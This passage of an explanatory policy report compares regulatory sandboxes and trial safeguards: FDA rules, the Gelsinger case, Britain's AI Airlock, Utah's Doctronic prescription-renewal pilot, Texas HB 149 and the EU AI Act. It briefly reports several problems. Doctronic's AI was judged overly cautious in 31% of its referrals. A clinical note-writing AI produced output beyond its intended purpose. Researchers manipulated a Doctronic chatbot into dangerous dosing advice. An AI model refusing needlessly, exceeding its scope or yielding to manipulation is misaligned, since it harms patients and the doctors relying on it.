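Part 812 contains a form of deemed approval, since a company can start a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. An ethics board must also explicitly approve the trial, which reduces the danger. The company needs explicit FDA approval as well if it wants to test a banned device or treat patients without their consent.

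An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, is a group that a hospital, university or other institution designates to review research on people. It can reject a trial or require changes, and it keeps reviewing the trial after it starts.

### When a patient cannot consent

A person in cardiac arrest cannot read a consent form, yet doctors need trials to learn which emergency treatments work. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) created what the agency called a "narrow exception" for this research. The current conditions are in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics board must find that the trial meets all of them, and a physician who has no other part in the trial must agree:

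- Patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need a trial to find out what works.
- Patients are too ill to consent, the treatment cannot wait for a representative's consent, and researchers cannot identify likely patients in advance.
- The treatment may benefit the patients directly, animal and other earlier studies support it, and its risks are reasonable.
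- Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the exception.

The rule also requires substitutes for most of what consent normally does.

| What consent does | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Informs patients of the risks | Researchers publish the plans and risks in the community beforehand, and tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can |
| Lets patients refuse | Researchers try to reach a legal representative, or else a relative who may object, while there is still time for the treatment to work |
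| Lets patients leave | The patient, representative or relative can end participation at any time without penalty |
| Lets patients judge whether the trial is worthwhile | Researchers or the board consult community representatives, and an independent committee monitors the data |

If an ethics board refuses such a trial, the company must tell the FDA and any other board it asks to review the same or a similar trial. The company therefore cannot quietly try one board after another until it finds a lenient one.

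The conditions still leave room for dispute. From 2003 to 2006 Northfield Laboratories used the exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute that never won FDA approval, on badly injured patients. There was a good case for using it in ambulances, which generally carried no blood. But the trial continued the treatment for up to 12 hours in hospital, where blood was available. Critics argued that blood was a satisfactory treatment, so the exception no longer applied once patients reached hospital.

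Since January 2024, ethics boards have also been able to waive or alter consent for trials that pose no more than minimal risk. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) requires that the trial be impracticable without the waiver and that the waiver not harm patients' rights or welfare. Researchers who use identifiable data or samples must show that anonymous ones would not work. They must also give patients relevant information afterwards where appropriate. A waiver might suit a study that compares an algorithm's readings of 50,000 old scans with the original diagnoses, because researchers could hardly trace every patient and the comparison would not change anyone's care.

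The FDA could not create this exception until Congress authorised it in December 2016. The agency then took seven years to finish the rule, but in 2017 it announced that it did not intend to object to such waivers in the meantime, in effect issuing a no-action letter to every researcher who met the conditions.

The emergency rules suggest how a regulator might protect other people who cannot consent, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car. A company could consult residents, publish its plans and appoint independent monitors. But these substitutes for consent would justify less risk on the road than in an emergency trial, because emergency patients may benefit directly from the experimental treatment, while a pedestrian gets little from a car's test run.

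### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that prevents the body from processing ammonia properly. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified cold virus that carried corrective genes. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction to the virus. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes his death as the first directly attributed to gene transfer.

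The trial came under the FDA's rules for experimental drugs, which also require consent, ethics-board review and accurate reporting. The FDA (2002) alleged in a notice to James Wilson, who led the study, that he had repeatedly and deliberately violated its rules. The notice offered Wilson a hearing and was not a final decision.

| Safeguard | What the FDA alleged |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule | The protocol required a halt after a single Grade III reaction, a serious one. Wilson did not stop the study after patients had such reactions |
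| Eligibility | One man's ammonia level was 91 micromoles the day before treatment, although the limit was 70 |
| Reports to the ethics board | In August 1999 Wilson wrote that "all participants have remained well", despite several Grade III reactions |
| Consent | A monkey that received the virus developed a life-threatening clotting disorder. Wilson then treated two more people without adding this risk to the consent form |

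Wilson acknowledged to the FDA that he should have updated the consent form. The published notice withholds patients' names, but Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* reports that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high when he started the trial. It also reports that Wilson owned stock in the company developing the therapy.

At a federal meeting that December, Wilson said human error by his team had not caused the death (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study*, 1999). He may have been right, since an eligible patient might also have died from the same dose. But the eligibility limits and the stopping rule existed to protect patients from risks the researchers did not yet understand.

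Nobody had waived these safeguards, but they failed, partly because the people responsible for checking compliance depended on the researchers. Penn's ethics board relied on Wilson's reports when it considered whether to allow higher doses. Wilson described himself as the trial's sponsor, responsible for overseeing compliance with the protocol, but the FDA found that he was also its lead investigator, which meant he was supervising himself.

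More honest reports might not have been enough either. In its reply to the FDA, described in the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the university conceded that it had reported two patients' side effects several months late. But it said the FDA had then had the full reports for more than six months when it expressly approved treating the next group in August 1999. If so, the regulator let the trial continue despite having important evidence.

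The history magazine Distillations reports that journalists and federal officials discovered several of the lapses in the weeks after the death. For example, the researchers had told the FDA that they would tighten the eligibility criteria but never did. Halim's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* reports that the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000. Five years later, the university paid $517,496 to settle the government's claim that its researchers had misled federal agencies, and the settlement imposed sanctions on three of the researchers, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005).

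A fixed rule protects patients very little unless someone who can see the original data checks during the trial that researchers are following it. An independent monitor who compared the man's laboratory result with the limit of 70 could have stopped the infusion the day before. Emergency trials without consent must have an independent committee to monitor the data, but in an ordinary device trial under Part 812, the monitor may be an employee of the company.

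### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, Britain's sandbox for medical AI, to study how companies can produce the evidence that device law requires. The sandbox does not waive any of that law. MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that an AI medical device must still meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 before it goes on the market.

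The Airlock tests AI without letting it affect patients' care. In the pilot, companies ran AI systems alongside doctors in hospitals, but nobody used the outputs to make decisions about patients. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) uses "real-world testing" much more narrowly than usual, to mean work with retrospective or synthetic data, and says that this is not a clinical investigation. Because its tests are limited in this way, the Airlock can do without most of the protections of a clinical trial.

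About 40 companies and institutions applied to the pilot, and four completed it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes what they tested:

- AutoMedica built a system that answers medical questions by looking up official clinical guidelines. It gave no invented answers to 436 questions, whereas a baseline model gave 23.
- Philips used a language model to create 4,000 artificial radiology reports and another to judge the results. The MHRA warned that a model that checks another model's work may repeat its errors.
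- OncoFlow tested ways to explain an AI system's cancer recommendations to doctors. The system sometimes produced unclear results when a patient's records conflicted.
- Newton's Tree monitored AI use at two hospitals, and found that staff at one relied on the AI too much. Fatigue and time pressure contributed.

AutoMedica's result is impressive, but 436 questions cannot show that a system never invents answers. A system that invented one answer in 145 on average would still have about a 5% chance of passing the same test.

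The second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, covered seven products, including TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Its developer tested a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the system. The safeguard significantly reduced out-of-scope behaviour in the virtual tests but had no significant effect on real consultations, because real doctors were not trying to manipulate the system. A second safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The developer found signs of output beyond the product's intended purpose in about 39% of real notes produced without active guardrails. Guardrails cut this to 20%, which is still high because the product's regulatory status depends on its intended purpose.

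The MHRA also concluded from the second phase that treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate, because users tend to check an AI's work less carefully as they come to trust it. Uber's operator in Tempe had stopped watching a car that rarely failed, and a doctor who has approved hundreds of accurate notes may behave similarly. A sandbox that requires a human reviewer should therefore also measure whether the reviewer still catches mistakes. Participants suggested tracking how long people spend on each review and how much of the AI's output they change. Planting a few known errors would be a more direct test.

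Several companies explored change control plans, in which a developer and its assessors agree in advance which updates the developer may make and which tests each update must pass. The NHS's tool for summarising hospital stays had a plan that covered changes to its prompts and even the underlying language model. The plan blocked any update that missed an agreed threshold. A plan like this might have helped the CFPB, which could not review Upstart's lending model as fast as the company changed it. The thresholds are hard to set, though. Eye2Gene, which helps diagnose genetic eye diseases, has so few patients that a statistical warning may come late or mean little.

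Like Wilson's reports, this evidence came from people with an interest in the result. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* notes that the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world testing and analysis themselves. In the pilot, the MHRA did not review the companies' technical files or see their test datasets. That is acceptable for a programme meant to find gaps in the rules, but participation does not prove that a product is safe.

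Participants mainly wanted the findings to lead to clearer guidance. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, a third phase opened in October 2026 and focuses on monitoring devices after they reach the market.

### Is trial ethics too slow for software?

Software developers have good reasons to dislike trial rules. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may want to improve an AI system every week. The MHRA accepts that many of its concepts were designed for static, predictable devices. Delaying an update that would correct a dangerous error can also harm patients. And software that summarises a patient's notes does not seem to need the same precautions as a virus injected into the liver.

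However, trial rules are more flexible than this suggests. Under Part 812, a company testing a lower-risk device does not have to apply to the FDA. It must still get an ethics board's approval and participants' consent, monitor the trial and report harm, and the board can overrule its claim that the risk is low. During a higher-risk trial, the company can make developmental changes that do not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation, but must notify the FDA within five working days of making them. The minimal-risk waiver removes the need for consent in many studies of old records.

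The objection is stronger for large updates. Replacing the language model underneath a product could count as a significant change and require approval in advance. Part 812 also sets no deadline for the ethics board, so a fast answer from the FDA may not help. Change control plans could reduce these delays, but in Britain a 2026 draft law would allow them only for products that an outside body assesses, which would exclude many lower-risk devices.

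The case for relaxing consent or harm reporting is much weaker, because neither depends on how often the software changes. Software can injure people without touching them, for instance by wrongly telling a doctor that a tumour is harmless. A developer in a hurry can run each new version silently alongside the existing process, as the Airlock's participants did, and fix its obvious faults before any patient depends on it. But silent tests cannot show how doctors will act on the system's advice, so the developer eventually has to run a trial in which a wrong answer could hurt someone.

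## Utah and Texas: state AI sandboxes in operation

Utah has let an AI system renew patients' prescriptions, whereas the AI Airlock kept its software out of patient care. Utah negotiates safeguards with each company and writes them into a contract. Texas has put some limits in a statute that sandbox officials cannot waive.

### Utah's first sandbox was for lawyers

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a legal services sandbox that relaxed the rules against non-lawyers owning law firms and the limits on who may practise law. Nabil's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (2024) lists help with marriage, business and immigration forms among the permitted services, and reports that the sandbox had admitted more than 30 organisations.

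The court judged every participant by the same three harms to consumers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, losing a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need. Participants had to report complaints, and few alleged harm relative to the thousands of services provided. But a customer with a badly drafted will or immigration form may not discover the mistake for years, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence of good advice.

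In 2024 the court limited the sandbox to companies that could show they would reach people poorly served by the existing market, and many participants left. The change had more to do with the sandbox's purpose of widening access to legal help than with the complaints.

### Regulatory mitigation agreements

A 2024 law created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce. Its main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes state rules for one company's product on agreed conditions. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the company's industry must also sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by a year each time.

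The statute requires each agreement to specify safeguards, consumer disclosures, reporting duties and limits on scope, but lets the parties decide how strict these should be. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that the law's definition of mitigation includes restitution to users, cure periods and civil fines. A company can therefore apparently negotiate compensation.

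One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, whose mental-health app schools can offer to teenagers. A chatbot may comfort a teenager after an argument with a friend, but if it starts treating depression, it may be practising therapy without a licence. A cure period suits this uncertainty because the company can correct a chatbot that has begun giving treatment before the state imposes a fine. A cure period doesn't help a suicidal teenager, who needs the chatbot to involve a person immediately.

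In 2025, with the AI office's support, Utah passed a law covering all mental-health chatbots. The law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what they may do with personal information, so these protections no longer depend on a company choosing to enter the sandbox.

### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. It then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

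Doctronic and Utah signed the contract in October 2025, and the service launched in January 2026. The table shows the main terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. No new prescriptions or changes to treatment |
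| Medicines | About 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances |
| Relief | The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising without a licence |
| Disclosure | Patients must learn that they are dealing with AI, how Doctronic uses their data and where to complain |
| Human review | A doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Doctors then check 5–10% each month |
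| Reporting | Monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agree with the AI, plus complaints and any harm Doctronic learns of |
| Breach | Doctronic must propose a remedy. If the AI office finds it inadequate, the relief ends |
| Termination | Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |

The breach clause works like a cure period with no fixed length. The agreement contains no fines of its own, so the main penalty is that Doctronic loses its protection and the licensing division can take action against it.

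The agreement limits what the system may do but doesn't cap the number of users. After the first 1,250 patients, Doctronic could serve the whole state while doctors checked one renewal in twenty. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) predicts that the pilot will quickly become one of the first large-scale uses of autonomous AI in medicine.

Under one clause of the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. This reduces accountability, even though the AI office says that a licensed doctor is responsible for every renewal and that the usual licensing standards still apply. A patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor has less reason to worry about renewals issued under their name.

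The agreement also exempts the system from a telehealth rule about keeping medical records and making them available to patients. Doctronic must log each of the system's decisions for review, which helps auditors, but a patient who wants to prove that the system ignored a symptom would need access to that log.

### Choosing the medicines

The pilot's safety depends in large part on its drug list. Besides controlled substances, the list is meant to exclude injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Clinical experts reviewed the company's proposed list and had several more drugs removed before the launch.

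Some risky drugs remained, and members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards objected to them. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding precautions for others:

- Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, the system should ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer is yes. Patients should also have recent laboratory results on file and see a doctor after about 90 days.
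- The system should never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and long-term prednisone users should see a doctor after 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These precautions are sensible, but they show that the original list had not excluded every drug that needs laboratory monitoring. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine.

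The same memo discussed whether the system should have to check a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected but not their kidney function or why a doctor changed a dose. The AI office accepted that this history matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. But pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without the full record, and by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict requirement might exclude many of the people who most need an easier way to renew prescriptions.

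As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse. This may be reasonable for an antihistamine, but the proposed laboratory tests would better protect patients taking a drug whose safe dose depends on kidney function.

### Who pays for a mistake?

The Doctronic agreement waives no legal remedies for people the AI harms. But the AI office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but they could still have discouraged an injured patient from suing.

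The state had promised not to take away patients' remedies, but it had not stopped the company from doing so. The memo, published four months after the launch, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements.

The office learned from this, and in October 2026 it published *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract with Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses and treats mild acne. Nolla may not use its terms to disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs, and must submit those terms for review before it starts. But the clause that preserves remedies is narrower than Doctronic's. It covers only people "physically harmed", and only remedies under laws that the agreement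 does not waive or modify. A patient whose acne photographs leaked could probably still sue under privacy law, but this clause does not guarantee it.

The right to sue is of little use if the company cannot pay. The AI office says that participants must now either hold malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure before they enrol a patient. Doctronic's 2025 agreement has no insurance clause and requires only that the company have adequate financial resources, though Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic obtained malpractice cover. Letting a start-up self-insure is risky because one serious injury could cost more than the company has.

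### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

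The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because only cases that the first doctor had questioned got a second opinion. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have sent the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the AI office has commissioned an independent review.

The state reported in its presentation that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer test than expecting the AI to match every doctor, since doctors disagree. But the reviewers judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, both doctors could approve a dangerous renewal, and their agreement would be counted as a success. The American College of Physicians, which opposes renewals without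 a doctor's review, argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to work independently.

Excessive caution is the safer kind of error, but it still takes up patients' time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might be justified, but some of the evidence from the first 250 patients would then describe an earlier version of the system. Upstart's regulator faced the same problem with the company's lending model.

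About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at worst. These results are reassuring about the service as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the AI working alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

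In January, security researchers at Mindgard tricked a Doctronic chatbot into giving dangerous dosing advice, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). Doctronic and the AI office replied that the researchers had tested the company's public chatbot. The office later said that an outside report had found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, but that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the risk to typical users and blocked controlled substances.

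The pilot was still in its first phase in mid-2026. To reach the next phase, the office now requires doctors to check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 in total, so easy allergy renewals can't qualify the system to renew blood thinners. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it.

### Different contracts, different safeguards

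Doctronic's contract requires it to measure how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no pass mark. Later contracts do.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews drugs for chronic conditions | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses and treats mild acne |
| First phase | One doctor reviews each renewal | One doctor reviews each renewal | Two doctors review each prescription |
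| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 contract | More than 98%, then more than 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a rule that the AI must never override, such as a ban on treating pregnant patients for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires Legion's system to hand a patient over to a clinician immediately if the system detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

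Neither of Doctronic's agreement rates, 91% or 97%, would have met Legion's standard, if the companies measure agreement in the same way. The differences may be justified, since a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong psychiatric drug, and requiring two doctors to agree with the AI is stricter than requiring one. But the contracts have no common measure like the three harms in Utah's legal sandbox, so it is hard to tell whether the state carefully adjusted the terms or a company negotiated easier ones.

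Incident reporting has improved too. Doctronic's 2025 contract requires it to report harm but sets no deadline. The AI office says that companies in its newer diagnosis-and-treatment pilots must report severe harm within 24 hours, and that each report immediately returns the system to full human review. By comparison, a company running a device trial in the US has ten working days to tell the FDA.

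### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps.

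The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also said that the AI office could modify or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed safety benchmarks.

This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not settle the board's main concern, which was what happens when doctors no longer check renewals in advance. The board could not block the pilot because its role is only advisory. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board and asked for its help assessing about 40 new proposals.

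Doctronic's founders argue that the pilot should be compared with the present system, in which patients go without medicine because they cannot get a timely renewal. In a reply quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they said that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. Even if that estimate is right, faster renewals would prevent only some of these deaths. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and his examples include patients who cannot afford the drug. The pilot could show how much renewals help if it measured whether its patients took their medicine more regularly than similar people elsewhere.

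### What a state cannot waive

A state can relax its own rules but not federal ones. States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under the state's authority. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts think the system falls under the FDA's jurisdiction.

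The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic is therefore like a firm with an informal no-action letter, since the agency could change its mind. The FDA's stance also leaves a commerce department supervising a medical test. If the FDA treated the pilot as a device trial, an ethics board would have to approve it, but Utah's agreement requires no such board. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes research on whether the system should undergo FDA review before it reaches the market.

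Utah's officials say that their agreements adjust only state law and that they coordinate with federal agencies. They also have a practical argument for going first, which is that a small, supervised pilot could give the FDA evidence it would otherwise lack. The argument depends on the state publishing results that outsiders can check, including what happens after doctors stop approving each renewal.

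### Texas writes down what officials may not waive

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026 and created a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. A company in the sandbox can test an AI system without a licence, registration or other authorisation that state law would normally require. A test can last up to 36 months, three times as long as a first agreement in Utah, and the department can extend it for good cause. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for breaking a law that the sandbox has waived.

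The statute then makes an exception: "The requirements of Subchapter B, Chapter 552, may not be waived". That subchapter contains the Act's core duties and prohibitions:

- Government agencies must tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, and healthcare providers must tell patients when they use it in treatment.
- Nobody may develop or deploy AI that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.
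- Government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment.
- Government bodies may not use AI to identify people from biometric data gathered without their consent, if this would infringe their rights.
- Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the sole intent of restricting constitutional rights.
- Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact is not enough to prove intent.
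- Nobody may develop or distribute AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

These rules are non-waivable in the strict sense, whereas Singapore's financial regulator only stated which requirements it intended to maintain.

Most of the list, however, concerns deliberate wrongdoing or government misconduct, and few legitimate companies would need a waiver of, for example, the ban on encouraging suicide. The prohibitions would not have covered Uber's failure to recognise a pedestrian or the missing hazard analysis for SpaceShipTwo, because nobody intended those harms. If a system like Doctronic's renewed the wrong drug in Texas, the only item on the list likely to help the patient would be the duty to disclose that AI was involved.

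Texas relies on the application and the officials who review it to protect against mistakes. An applicant must assess how the test could affect consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will limit any harm. Participants then report every quarter on the system's performance, their efforts to reduce risks, and consumer feedback. Utah requires monthly reports, and three months is a long time to wait for news of an injury. The Texas AI council or another agency can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk to public safety or violates federal law or a state law that has not been waived.

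ABC News describes Texas as one of the states waiving rules for AI, but it is unclear whether any company has entered the Texas sandbox. It is therefore also unclear whether any applicant has asked the state to remove an item from its fixed list.

### Contract or statute?

Utah's method produces safeguards that fit the product, such as required questions about bleeding before an AI renews apixaban. A legislature would be unlikely to think of that requirement. Utah's AI office can also correct a contract within months, while the Texas legislature normally meets only every two years.

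But when a safeguard is negotiated, patients depend on officials to notice a problem and insist on a solution. Doctronic's first patients used a service whose terms disclaimed liability for malpractice, because nobody had prohibited this in the contract. Nolla's patients have better protection because they came later. Utah could now put the general safeguards, such as the ban on liability disclaimers and the insurance requirement, in its statute and continue to negotiate the lists of medicines and the questions the AI must ask.

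## The European Union: AI testing with almost nothing waived

Texas lists the rules that its sandbox officials may not waive, while the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials waive almost nothing. The Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk", such as software that filters job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements including accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

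Suppose a company has built software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It could try the software out in a sandbox, test it on real applicants outside one, or go straight to the conformity assessment.

### Protection from fines

The current text of Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires every EU country to set up or join at least one AI sandbox. The company and the authority agree on a plan to develop and test the system for a limited time before it goes on the market, and officials advise the company on how to comply.

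If the company keeps to the plan and follows the guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the Act. Regulators that enforce other laws, such as data protection law, may not fine it under those laws either if they actively supervised the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on complying. This protection could be valuable, because for most breaches the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

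This protection covers only fines, however. The authorities keep their other powers, and the company remains liable for any damage the test causes to third parties, so injured people keep claims that a waiver might have defeated. But unlike California's rules for self-driving cars, Article 57 does not require the company to carry insurance or show that it can pay.

The authority can suspend the test or remove the company from the sandbox, temporarily or permanently, if its officials judge that there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. In Singapore's financial sandbox, by contrast, one ground for ending a test applies only if the firm acknowledges that it cannot fix a flaw.

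At the end of its time in the sandbox, the company receives an exit report on its activities and results. Authorities and assessors must take the report "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The public can read the exit report only if the company and the authority both agree. Each authority writes an annual report on the sandbox, covering incidents and lessons learnt, and must publish at least a summary of it.

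### Ten conditions for reusing personal data

European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, so a hospital that X-rays patients to diagnose them cannot simply give the images to a software developer. Article 59 of the AI Act makes an exception for AI sandboxes, the clearest case of the Act relaxing a rule. The developer must meet all ten conditions listed in the European Commission's *Article 59*.

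| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Public interest | The system serves a substantial public interest in health or public safety, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services |
| Necessity | The developer needs the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data would not work |
| Monitoring | The developer can detect high risks to people's rights and stop the processing |
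| Isolation | The data stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter |
| Sharing | The developer shares the original data only as data protection law allows, and never shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it |
| No effect on individuals | The processing does not lead to decisions affecting the people in the data, or interfere with their data protection rights |
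| Deletion | The developer protects the data and deletes them when it leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends |
| Logs | The developer keeps records of the processing while it takes part |
| Documentation | The developer keeps a full description of the training and testing, with the results |
| Publication | The authority's website carries a short summary of the project, without sensitive details of police, border or asylum work |

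The public-interest condition excludes many developers. Recruitment and private lending are not on the list, so neither the warehouse software nor a European version of Upstart could use Article 59, although the Act treats both as high-risk. The condition about effects on individuals lets a developer train a scan-reading system on old X-rays but not use the results to treat the patients who were X-rayed.

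All other data protection duties and rights still apply, according to the European Commission's *Recital 140*. *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the approach very restrictive. That is fair for the permitted uses, but a careful developer would isolate the data, keep logs and delete the data afterwards anyway.

Developers also need Article 59 less than they did. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The permission, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has strict conditions but does not require joining a sandbox. A lender could use it to check its model for the kind of disparity Upstart's monitor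 investigated.

### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. The table lists the main conditions of Article 60, drawn from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, and the consent rules in Article 61.

| Safeguard | Rule |
|---|---|
| Approval | The company submits a testing plan to the national authority. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law does not allow tacit approval |
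| Registration | The company registers the test, usually in an EU database |
| Duration | Six months at most, plus another six if the company notifies the authority first |
| Consent | People agree beforehand, after the company has explained the test, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason |
| Vulnerable groups | The company protects people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability |
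| Oversight | Qualified people with the authority to act oversee the test |
| Reversibility | Somebody can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions |
| Incidents | The company reports serious incidents, and suspends or ends the test if it cannot immediately reduce the risk |
| Liability | The company is liable for damage under ordinary law |

The approval rule is a form of deemed approval, like the FDA's for device trials, but it doesn't also require review by an ethics board. The AI Act preserves any ethical review that other laws require, which helps in medicine. A test of recruitment software might not need such a review, so it could start before anyone outside the company has read the plan.

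Reversibility limits the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If the warehouse software wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer must be able to reconsider the application. But reversing a decision does not always undo its effects. If an AI system misses a tumour, rereading the scan months later cannot undo the delay in treatment. Somebody also has to notice the mistake. Article 61 helps by requiring the company to tell participants how to ask for a reversal.

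Incident reports could arrive too late to protect other participants. The Act generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days for a death, whereas the deadline for reporting severe harm in Utah's newer medical pilots is 24 hours.

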